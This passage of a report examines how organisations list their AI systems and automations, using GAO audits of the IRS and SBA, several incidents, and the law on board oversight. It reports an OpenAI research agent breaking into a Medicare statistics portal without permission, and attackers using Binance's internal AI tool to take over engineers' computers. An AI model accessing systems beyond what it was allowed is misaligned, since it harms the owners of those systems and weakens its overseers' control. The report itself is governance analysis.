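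The latest total is 3,611 AI uses at 56 US federal agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of these were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reports that about 9% had been retired and that the total excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

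Even the growth rate depends on which version of the 2024 list is the baseline. Government Executive compares the total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and gets an increase of 105%. FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70%, which fits the 2,133 uses that the 2024 inventory "ultimately included". The lower count probably came from an earlier version, before some agencies had reported. Comparing against it would count some late reporting in 2024 as growth in 2025.

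The total also leaves out much of the AI in purchased software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate entry for every use that relies on standard commercial products, and lets agencies report such uses in a consolidated form instead. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but it means one of the most ambitious public inventories of AI doesn't try to list every embedded AI service.

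The lists are also hard to compare over time. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. Some uses also lack a permanent identifier, so if an agency renames a chatbot and changes its description, an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is new.

### What the tax agency left out

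The most informative audit covers a single agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), auditors checked the entries in the IRS's internal AI inventory and also read documents and interviewed officials to look for AI that was missing from it.

The IRS's inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 on its first list in August 2022. Much of this growth came from new uses, since the IRS had started 84 of the 126 in the previous three years. But the IRS was also finding older uses, and GAO identified 43 that had begun before August 2022 and didn't appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

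The first list contained roughly a fifth of the uses eventually found. The share is 19% (10 of at least 53) if the 43 are in addition to the original 10, and 23% (10 of at least 43) if the 43 include them. The true share could be lower, since some uses may never have been found.

This comes closer to measuring completeness than the surveys or the vendors' scans do, but it covers only one agency at one time. The IRS made the first list for publication, so it may have deliberately omitted sensitive uses. The rules on which technologies to include also changed later. Still, the first list was the only one the agency had at the time, so officials who relied on it would have missed most of the AI being developed or used.

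The inventory improved, but new entries could still take a long time to appear. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats. It didn't add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

GAO also found that the inventory left out ID.me's AI altogether. The company verified taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology, but IRS officials said they hadn't known it was using AI. The IRS started adding two ID.me entries after GAO raised the issue.

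Criminal investigators, by contrast, knew about their AI tools, which collected information online to help build cases. They said the earlier rules were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing them might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory, with the details in a separate restricted one.

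These omissions were important because identity checks affect whether people can get into their tax accounts, and the other tools can help the government build a criminal case against someone. An inventory that listed every internal chatbot but not these tools could be nearly complete by number and still miss some of the AI that affects people most.

GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries on the IRS's list of uses. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. At least 10% of entries didn't name all the business units involved, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

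GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use of AI. The IRS had developed an AI tool to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later used it to select returns that might break the rules. The IRS kept all three uses in a single entry because they had similar goals, while GAO wanted separate entries because they affected different taxpayers and could have different risks. GAO's approach is better for tracking who authorized each use, because an official who approved the tool for research hadn't necessarily approved using it to decide whom to investigate.

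An inventory can also save money. Two IRS units had AI tools that analysed the same tax form to find possible audit issues. Officials responsible for one of the tools said they might not have spent time and resources on a newer tool if they had known about the other unit's work sooner.

### When the people who keep the list leave

The IRS began reviewing the quality of each entry in 2024 but suspended these reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. The team that oversaw AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. It began accepting entries with little more than a name, a business unit and a contact.

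Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is defensible when a team can't check everything, because a name and a contact let somebody ask questions. But if the contact leaves, the entry may be of little use. IRS officials reported that sudden departures had made it harder to find out whether some projects were active, paused or cancelled.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had even more trouble. Its officials believed it had no AI uses to publish from 2021 to 2023, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, an audit from May 2026. But the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials had missed it because they hadn't asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

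In 2024, the SBA introduced a central form for reporting AI and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it didn't. Officials couldn't tell GAO why. They had no records of the main decisions or procedures, and the staff responsible had left. The agency also changed chief information officers several times in early 2025, as FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports.

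The SBA published its first list on 12 March 2026, more than five years after the original executive order. It contained seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025. But officials told GAO that these projects were still in early development and had no end users. A reader of the list could easily have thought the agency was already relying on them.

The SBA's inventory no longer had an owner, and in February 2026 the agency was still working out who should be responsible for it. GAO recommended that the SBA define roles and responsibilities for the inventory and document its procedures, and the SBA agreed.

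### Why the legal duty wasn't enough

Congress required agencies to list their AI, but the rules on what to include kept changing, and IRS officials described the definition of AI as a moving target. In 2023, agencies had to report every regression model, including simple ones that estimate how one quantity depends on others, but in 2024 they no longer had to. An agency that followed the rules could have dropped a model from its inventory while still using it in the same way.

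A company can avoid some of this confusion by choosing one definition and keeping it. It can also list software by the decisions the software makes, whether or not it contains AI. That list would be longer, but it wouldn't change when the popular definition of AI does.

Scattered records are harder to fix. The SBA's information office didn't know about a tool used for loans, and some Australian firms may have had models in several registers. At the IRS, about 80% of AI uses involved some contracting, but in May 2025 the procurement office hadn't searched its existing contracts for AI, which would have meant examining thousands of documents. Officials noted that a keyword search could miss some uses, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it.

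Such a search could still have found some of the missing entries. An official who had tested one thought it was feasible, and the IRS already had software, listed in the AI inventory, that used AI to help search the full text of its contracts. But the procurement office and the AI team hadn't worked together to choose search terms or examine the likely matches.

Poor communication caused some omissions too. IRS policy required staff to report all AI, but until 2026 it didn't explicitly mention AI supplied under a contract. Officials responsible for some missing tools knew the agency had a governance process but didn't realise it covered theirs. A company that asks its staff to "report all AI" could get the same result. It would probably learn more by asking whether any supplier, spreadsheet or program helps decide who gets a loan.

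Nobody routinely compared the lists with other evidence, so an agency could publish an inventory on time, with every field filled in, and still omit important systems. An agency that believed it had nothing to report was even less likely to discover its mistake. The incomplete register in Australia shows that this can also happen at a firm with a clear policy and a dedicated system.

Outside scrutiny did help. The Australian firm found its missing models while answering ASIC, and the IRS began listing ID.me after GAO asked about it. The IRS also clarified its policy while GAO was completing the audit, and agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. But GAO can't audit every list every year, so agencies need to do some checking themselves.

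### How far other companies resemble them

Large financial firms are probably better than most companies at keeping inventories. Supervisors can ask to see their records, and many banks already had staff who kept track of statistical models. A retailer or manufacturer of the same size may have no such supervisor or staff. If banks have trouble identifying the AI in purchased software, other companies probably do too.

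A large bank has more departments, suppliers and old systems than a small company, whose owner may know everyone who could have installed an AI tool. But small companies have fewer specialists, and the two firms in ASIC's review whose governance clearly lagged behind their use of AI were both relatively small. Another nine firms had little AI governance, but they also used little AI, so ASIC didn't consider them a significant risk at the time.

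In 2025, federal agencies went through large staff cuts, a hiring freeze and changes in presidential policy within a few months. Most companies don't experience that much disruption at once, so the SBA and IRS inventories may have deteriorated faster than a typical company's would. A merger or a round of redundancies at a company could still have a similar effect, especially if only one or two people maintain the list.

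Agencies also publish their inventories, which gives them a reason to withhold some uses. A company's internal list can be more candid, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes as they can a public one, and it may go unread until something goes wrong.

The biggest difference may be in the software itself. Most of the AI systems in these reviews were projects with a budget and a team, such as a fraud model or a customer chatbot. IRS staff have to add a new use to the inventory when it begins, generally meaning when a manager formally approves resources for it. There is no such approval for an agent an employee builds with an office tool, or for a script another agent writes. The agencies and banks struggled to list even the software somebody had decided to develop or buy, which should have been easier to track.

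## Incidents in which a company did not know what its software could do

Incidents can show what harm a gap in a company's knowledge of its software might do, while audits can show only that its list is incomplete. In each of the four cases below, the organisations involved were surprised by what some software could reach or how it behaved. The same four questions apply to each case: whether the software was on any list, what authority it held, who owned it, and how the company found out. The published accounts are most useful on the last question. They contain much less about lists and owners, probably because investigators were trying to explain a loss rather than check the company's records.

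### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was a US brokerage firm that traded shares by computer. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's trading platform and filled each one by placing one or more "child" orders on the market, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought in 2013. The router followed fixed rules and used no AI.

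It failed on 1 August 2012, after a series of small oversights:

1. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code for it on its servers.
2. That code had once kept count of the shares traded, so that it stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. Knight moved the counting feature to another part of the program and never retested the old code.
3. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No other technician checked.
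4. Orders for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange reached the eighth server and set off the old code. The router then couldn't recognise when it had filled an order, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, so it kept sending more.

In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of unintended orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, Advisor.ca reports. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

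Knight certainly knew about its router, and any list of important systems would have included it. But a list with one line per system wouldn't have mentioned a function in the router that nobody used any more. The accounts of the case describe a technician who missed a server, but they don't name anyone responsible for deciding whether to keep the old code.

Knight Capital's code could commit the firm's money in the market, and no effective control stood between it and the exchange. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists some of the controls that the SEC found missing. Knight had no adequate way to keep code it no longer meant to use from being activated, to stop a system that was behaving abnormally, or to guide staff through a serious incident.

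Knight could have found out before trading began that morning, because one of its internal systems had already sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and each person in a group can easily assume that somebody else is dealing with an email. The SEC fairly treated them as a missed opportunity, though it would help to know how many similar emails the same people received on an ordinary morning.

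Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). Because the firm settled, no court tested the findings at trial.

A botched software update set off Knight's failure. An incomplete installation normally means that a new feature doesn't work on one machine, but this one cost Knight $460 million because code that the firm no longer used still had the authority to trade. The address script from earlier in this report has the same weakness on a much smaller scale, because it kept its database key after the errors had stopped.

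### Drift's keys to its customers' records

Drift is an AI chat agent that many companies use on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. A company can connect Drift to Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records, so that Drift can pass on the details of promising visitors.

The connection relies on an OAuth token, a string of characters that one application presents to another instead of a password. The token is a machine identity that gives Drift standing access, which remains available between uses without anyone logging in again. Some tokens also let an application obtain new ones when the old ones expire, so a connection that an administrator approved in a minute can last for years. The receiving system generally can't distinguish the application from a thief presenting the same token.

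McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens that connected its Drift software to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. The intruders then used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems, mostly between 8 and 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

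The stolen data included support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). The thieves were also looking for keys to other systems, such as cloud storage and databases. A support case can easily contain such a key if somebody pasted it in while asking for help, so a company that thought of Drift as a chat window could have its databases put at risk.

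Copying records isn't decision authority as this report defines it, because it doesn't bind the company or change anything in its systems. But the token would have mattered either way, because the customer had given an outside product continuous access and had to rely on the supplier to guard it. The AI played no known part in the theft, and a chat tool with scripted answers and the same token would have been just as useful to the thieves. AI matters here mostly because it gives companies a reason to connect such tools to more of their data.

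Most customers seem to have learned of the problem from others. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected "a security issue" in Drift and asked customers to renew its connection to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice didn't mention the tokens that had already been stolen. Google published its warning on 26 August, 18 days after the first known theft of data and eight days after the last. Salesforce's own platform had no flaw for its security staff to find and repair.

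Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google's researchers then discovered the thieves had also used tokens for other products connected to Drift. On 9 August the thieves had opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* advised replacing the credentials for every application connected to Drift. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens they controlled, which cut off the known routes of access, but each customer still had to work out what had gone through them.

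A customer had to establish several things in a hurry:

- whether any part of the company used Drift, or had once tried it and left the connection in place
- which systems Drift could reach, and which records its token could read in each
- which records somebody had actually copied, and over what period
- whether those records contained passwords or keys, and who could replace them without breaking something

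*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), a retrospective by the security vendor Darktrace, dates the attack from early August, when the intruders began taking the data. But they had been inside Salesloft since March, so a careful customer would have wanted to check its logs back to March, if it still had them.

The public accounts don't show how many of the 700 companies had Drift on a list, or who at each company was responsible for the connection, which presumably varied. The marketing department may have chosen the product and an administrator approved the token, possibly without either knowing what the other had agreed to.

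### Binance's internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies. Most public information about the theft comes from a report Binance released on 3 November.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) give the sequence of events from that report. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a program that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code as part of a fake interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that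 engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of the first engineer and another colleague. Nine days later, they used those two computers to start the theft.

Binance's account, as reported in these articles, doesn't cover what the AI tool was for, what it was allowed to do on other people's computers, or who was responsible for it. The lesson depends on those details. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' machines, it had a great deal of authority. If it only passed along something that colleagues trusted, the weak point was that trust, and a list of the tool's permissions might have looked harmless. Because the tool was internal, somebody at Binance presumably knew it existed, but it may not have been in an inventory, or its entry may not have described its access.

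Later statements by Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, suggest that access was part of the problem. She said that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), which is about employees' access to sensitive information. According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Yahoo Finance report, she also said that the theft might be connected to overly broad access rights granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools. The summary adds that nobody has yet established the final technical cause.

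So Binance may have granted the excessive access deliberately, to get the tools working quickly. It is not known whether anyone recorded which permissions it had loosened, and for how long. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls and invited three outside security companies to audit it, so some of these details may still come out.

The AI tool was only one step in the theft. Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were familiar: a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has some business interest in emphasizing the fake interview, but his list matches Binance's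 account.

The broad permission deserves at least as much attention as the AI tool. The first engineer's computer held a token that let its holder install software on Binance's systems. The attackers needed that token to start the theft, and it would have been just as dangerous if they had reached the computer without the AI tool. They might well have found another way, since they had been working on the same team for months, but the published account doesn't show whether they would have.

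Binance learned of the theft from an internal alert about large transfers. Neither article mentions an earlier warning about the AI tool, which the attackers had used nine days before. The first thefts took four minutes, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began. Suspending withdrawals couldn't stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft was under way. After the theft, issuers and others froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which reduced the damage.

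### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

The last case concerns a delay. In June 2026, an internal agent at the AI developer OpenAI, which was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public product, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show when each organisation learned of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

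| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
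| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies know | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The difference is probably due to time zones, since the agent acted before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia.

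In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach. OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach, but before that it had apparently been unaware of it for almost twice as long. It found the breach by going back over "billions" of agent runs, so it already had a record of what its agent had done, but nobody had looked at the relevant part.

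The timeline doesn't show whether the agent was on a list or had an owner. The agent's authority is clearer. Services Australia had opened the portal to the public for statistics but hadn't given anyone permission to read its internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

Unlike the companies in the other cases, Services Australia was dealing with an agent that wasn't its own, so even a perfect inventory of the agency's AI would not have included it. The agency depended on OpenAI to notice, and then on its own staff to read an email sent to an address for tips from the public.

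### Why cases can't show how common the problem is

The Knight and Drift cases show that a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars through code it no longer uses, and that one supplier's tokens can expose the records of hundreds of customers at once. To estimate how often such incidents happen, we would also need to know how many companies have old code on a server or a forgotten chat connection and are never harmed by it, and nobody has counted them.

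The cases that become public are also unusual. Knight's losses drew in a regulator with the power to investigate. Google's researchers tracked the Drift thefts across many companies. Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion from customers who wanted to withdraw their money. But a company whose script pays the same supplier twice every March may never notice, and if it does, it will ask for the money back and tell no one. Such mistakes could easily be more common than the dramatic ones and could even cost more in total, but hardly any accounts of them have been published.

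The losses in the famous cases are therefore a poor guide to what a typical company could lose. A vendor that cites Knight's $460 million loss alongside the number of unlisted accounts in an average firm is combining two largely unrelated figures.

Counting attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before one succeeded. The 57 include only the threats Binance noticed, and nothing suggests that they all involved its AI tools, so we can't conclude that such attacks succeed about once in 58 times. The count does show that the theft wasn't typical of the threats the exchange's defences faced.

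Public databases of AI incidents have these limits and others. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news reports. One entry, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), published five months before the theft, reports that Binance credited its AI systems with stopping $10.53 billion in risky funds. Because the monitor includes reports of AI preventing harm, anyone using the number of entries to measure AI failures would have to read them first. The number of entries might also rise from one year to the next because journalists had become more interested in AI.

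Hindsight also makes these incidents harder to judge, because once investigators have traced a loss to a missing control, the control seems obviously necessary. Other brokers in 2012 may have had unused code and unread emails too. The companies involved also have reasons to describe the incidents in ways that favour them. Binance's report emphasises how many techniques the attackers combined, which may be accurate but also makes the exchange look less careless. The SEC's findings on Knight are more reliable in this respect, because the agency's own reputation wasn't at stake.

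### Whether an inventory would have prevented the losses

An ordinary inventory probably wouldn't have prevented Knight's loss, because it would have listed the router, which everyone already knew about. It would have needed an entry for the retired function, with somebody responsible for deleting it. That could have prevented the loss, but so could a simple comparison of the code on the eight servers, or a limit on how much the router could trade. The limit would have worked even if Knight had known nothing about the old code.

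A good record of which code was running on each server could still have shortened the search that day. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so finding the faulty server ten minutes sooner would have saved it about $100 million.

No customer's inventory could have stopped the theft at Salesloft. An inventory could have helped some customers beforehand, if a review had led them to remove a Drift connection they no longer used or restrict what it could read. Customers that still needed the connection would have benefited mainly afterwards, because their staff could have looked up which systems to check and whose keys to replace instead of asking every department.

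Binance is the hardest case to judge because little is known about the AI tool. An inventory entry that recorded only the tool's name and purpose would have made no difference. A review of what the tool could reach might have closed the route that the attackers used on 20 October, and a review of the engineer's token might have closed a more important one. An inventory that also recorded how to revoke each authorisation could have shortened the theft, which lasted nearly four hours, if somebody had tested the instructions.

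Listing the agent would have been easier for OpenAI than monitoring it. The company needed to notice what the agent was doing at the time, or at least check its records sooner than 54 days later. A company can use an inventory to identify which agents to watch, but a person or other software still has to watch them.

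## What law and supervisors require of boards

No general law in the US, the UK or the EU makes every company keep a list of its AI agents and automations. A few kinds of organisation, such as US federal agencies, must keep an inventory. Directors of almost any company have a broader duty to oversee its risks, but courts usually examine whether they met that duty only after something has gone badly wrong. Supervisors and standards bodies also recommend inventories in their guidance, but ignoring it doesn't necessarily break the law.

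When a framework "requires" an inventory, a director should therefore ask who can enforce that requirement. Nobody could fine the invoice company from the first section just for leaving its matching script off its inventory. But if its agent approves a fraudulent invoice, the company loses the money whether or not it had listed the agent, and shareholders may ask what the directors did about the risk.

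### A company answers for its software

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the customer had no reason to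 trust one more than the other.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot could only give information, not issue refunds. Still, the principle is ordinary and would be hard for companies to avoid elsewhere. The tribunal also didn't need to ask whether anyone senior at Air Canada knew what the chatbot was telling people, and not knowing wouldn't have helped the airline.

A US case about hiring software has gone further in examining delegated decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for personnel departments, claiming its tools had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disabilities. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent in the legal sense. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to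 join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

That July, the judge also told Workday to produce a list of the customers that had switched on certain AI features. An employer without its own record could learn from a lawsuit against its supplier that it had switched those features on.

### When directors can be personally liable

A ruling against a company doesn't make its directors pay. To recover money from them, shareholders usually have to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The best-known law on such claims comes from Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

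The oversight duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the judge approved a settlement that gave shareholders promises of better compliance but no money. He wrote that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not trying to set up a reasonable system for informing the board. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

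Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and gave it two parts. Directors breach their duty if they:

1. utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or
2. set up a system but then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention.

In both cases, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. It doesn't allow this for disloyalty, and the court treats bad faith as a form of disloyalty.

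*Stone* shows how much room this leaves directors. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. It had a compliance department, staff training and regular reports to the board. Although these hadn't worked, the court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the directors had made a real attempt at oversight.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a plaintiff could get past this stage. Blue Bell made ice cream and little else. In 2015, its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to directors. Blue Bell replied that it had complied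 with food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court wasn't satisfied, because food safety was "mission critical" and the board itself had made no effort to monitor it.

The ruling only let the lawsuit continue. The case later settled for $60 million, so no court decided at trial whether Blue Bell's directors had acted in bad faith. The successful claims typically end this way. They matter mainly because a claim that survives an early motion to dismiss can be expensive to settle.

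### Whether unknown agents could support a claim

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on whether a board failed to oversee its company's AI agents. The closest precedents are about cybersecurity, and they favour directors.

In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in a product that up to 18,000 customers had installed. Shareholders sued the directors, pointing out that the committee responsible for cybersecurity hadn't reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision a year later. The lower court accepted that the oversight might have been poor, but saw no sign of bad faith. It also noted that oversight claims had usually succeeded where the company itself broke the law, whereas SolarWinds was the victim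 of a crime. In 2021, the same court had dismissed a similar claim over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott.

A claim based only on an incomplete inventory would therefore almost certainly fail. If a clothing retailer discovers 300 forgotten scripts that format its sales reports, for example, nobody has broken a law and the scripts aren't central to its business.

A consumer lender whose agents approve and refuse loans would be in a weaker position, because lending is most of its business and lending laws forbid discrimination. Suppose its agents illegally refused applicants for a year, and the board's records contain no discussion of automated lending, no committee responsible for it and no request for a report. That looks much like Blue Bell. The shareholders would still have to persuade a court that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, but Delaware courts have been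 willing to infer this when a board made no effort to oversee a central risk.

The second part of the test would apply if the lender did have a system. Suppose its auditors report that 40 of the agents that decide on loans have no known owner. The directors note the report in the minutes and never discuss it again. If one of those agents then breaks the law, the minutes are evidence that the directors ignored a warning.

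Directors who try to avoid this by never asking for such reports risk failing the first part of the test instead. But the law rewards effort much more than results. A company whose directors ordered an inventory in good faith could probably defeat an oversight claim, even if the inventory was as incomplete as the US tax agency's first one. Delaware law therefore gives a board a reason to start an inventory and follow up on warnings, but much less reason to find out whether the inventory is complete.

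Shareholders also have to make their case before they can demand most of the company's internal documents. They typically begin by asking to inspect its books and records. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law mostly limits them to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. An engineer's message complaining about unknown agents would be hard to obtain this way, so the shareholders' case depends heavily on what reached the board.

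In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, such as a head of personnel, also owe a duty of oversight within their areas and should pass serious warnings upwards. The bad-faith requirement applies to them too. For overseeing agents, this duty may be more practical than the directors' duty, because a chief information officer is much more likely than a director to know that the company's list of agents is wrong.

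English law expects more of directors on paper. Under the Companies Act 2006, they must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and carelessness can be a breach. The case most relevant to software arose from the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. The trader Nick Leeson had run up losses of more than £800 million that his superiors hadn't understood or questioned. In proceedings to ban three of the bank's directors from running companies, the court held that directors may delegate tasks but must still supervise how others carry them out, and must keep themselves informed about the business. The duty to supervise is probably no weaker when a director delegates the same task to an AI agent. English shareholders rarely sue directors for carelessness, however, so the stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk of paying damages.

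### US bank guidance leaves agents out

Banks have more specific instructions. In 2011, two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, guidance on banks' statistical models. They told each bank to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, and to make someone responsible for a firm-wide list. They also expected the board to help set the bank's approach to the risk from models and keep that risk within acceptable limits.

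On 17 April 2026, these two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a more permissive version, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" but does not tell banks to keep one. According to the guidance, a good inventory has enough information for a bank to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together, including the risk that several share the same data or assumptions. The guidance mentions models "under development or in use" but no longer mentions recently retired ones. It recommends clear roles and accountability but does not give the board a role of its own.

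The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and even they don't have to follow it. A bank won't face supervisory criticism just for disregarding it, but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

More importantly for agents, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the invoice company were a large bank, the guidance would not cover the approval agent, because it is agentic, or the matching script and the payment job, because they follow fixed rules. Only the reading feature might be covered, if it used an older kind of AI and its output counted as a quantitative estimate. A bank could therefore follow SR 26-2 fully and have none of the four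 in its model inventory.

The agencies' stated reason is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also uses. There is a practical case for waiting, because much of the guidance concerns checking a model's estimates against actual outcomes. A bank can compare the number of defaults a model predicted with the number that occurred, but it is less clear what to compare when an agent answers emails and changes customer records. Rules written for the agents of 2026 could also be out of date within a year.

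Those are good reasons not to prescribe tests for agents, but they don't explain leaving agents off a list. A bank can record that an agent exists, what it may do and who owns it without knowing how to validate it. A bank arguably needs that record more when the technology is changing quickly. The guidance also excludes the software most likely to act on its own, while covering a conventional model that only informs a loan officer.

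The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for agents and any other tools the guidance doesn't cover, using its own risk management practices. A careful bank may well apply its model rules to agents. But a risk manager who wants a reluctant department to list its agents can no longer cite the supervisors' guidance. The OCC has also withdrawn its examiners' handbook on models.

In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but gave no date. A request for information only collects comments, so any guidance on agents would come after the agencies had read them, and probably after they had also consulted on a draft.

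### Singapore includes them

Singapore's financial supervisor, MAS, took the opposite approach. On 7 October 2026, it issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The guidelines explicitly include generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

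The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects a financial institution's board and senior management to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountability, and to set the institution's risk appetite, management framework and policies. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's other main expectations. Institutions should identify, assess and manage AI risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

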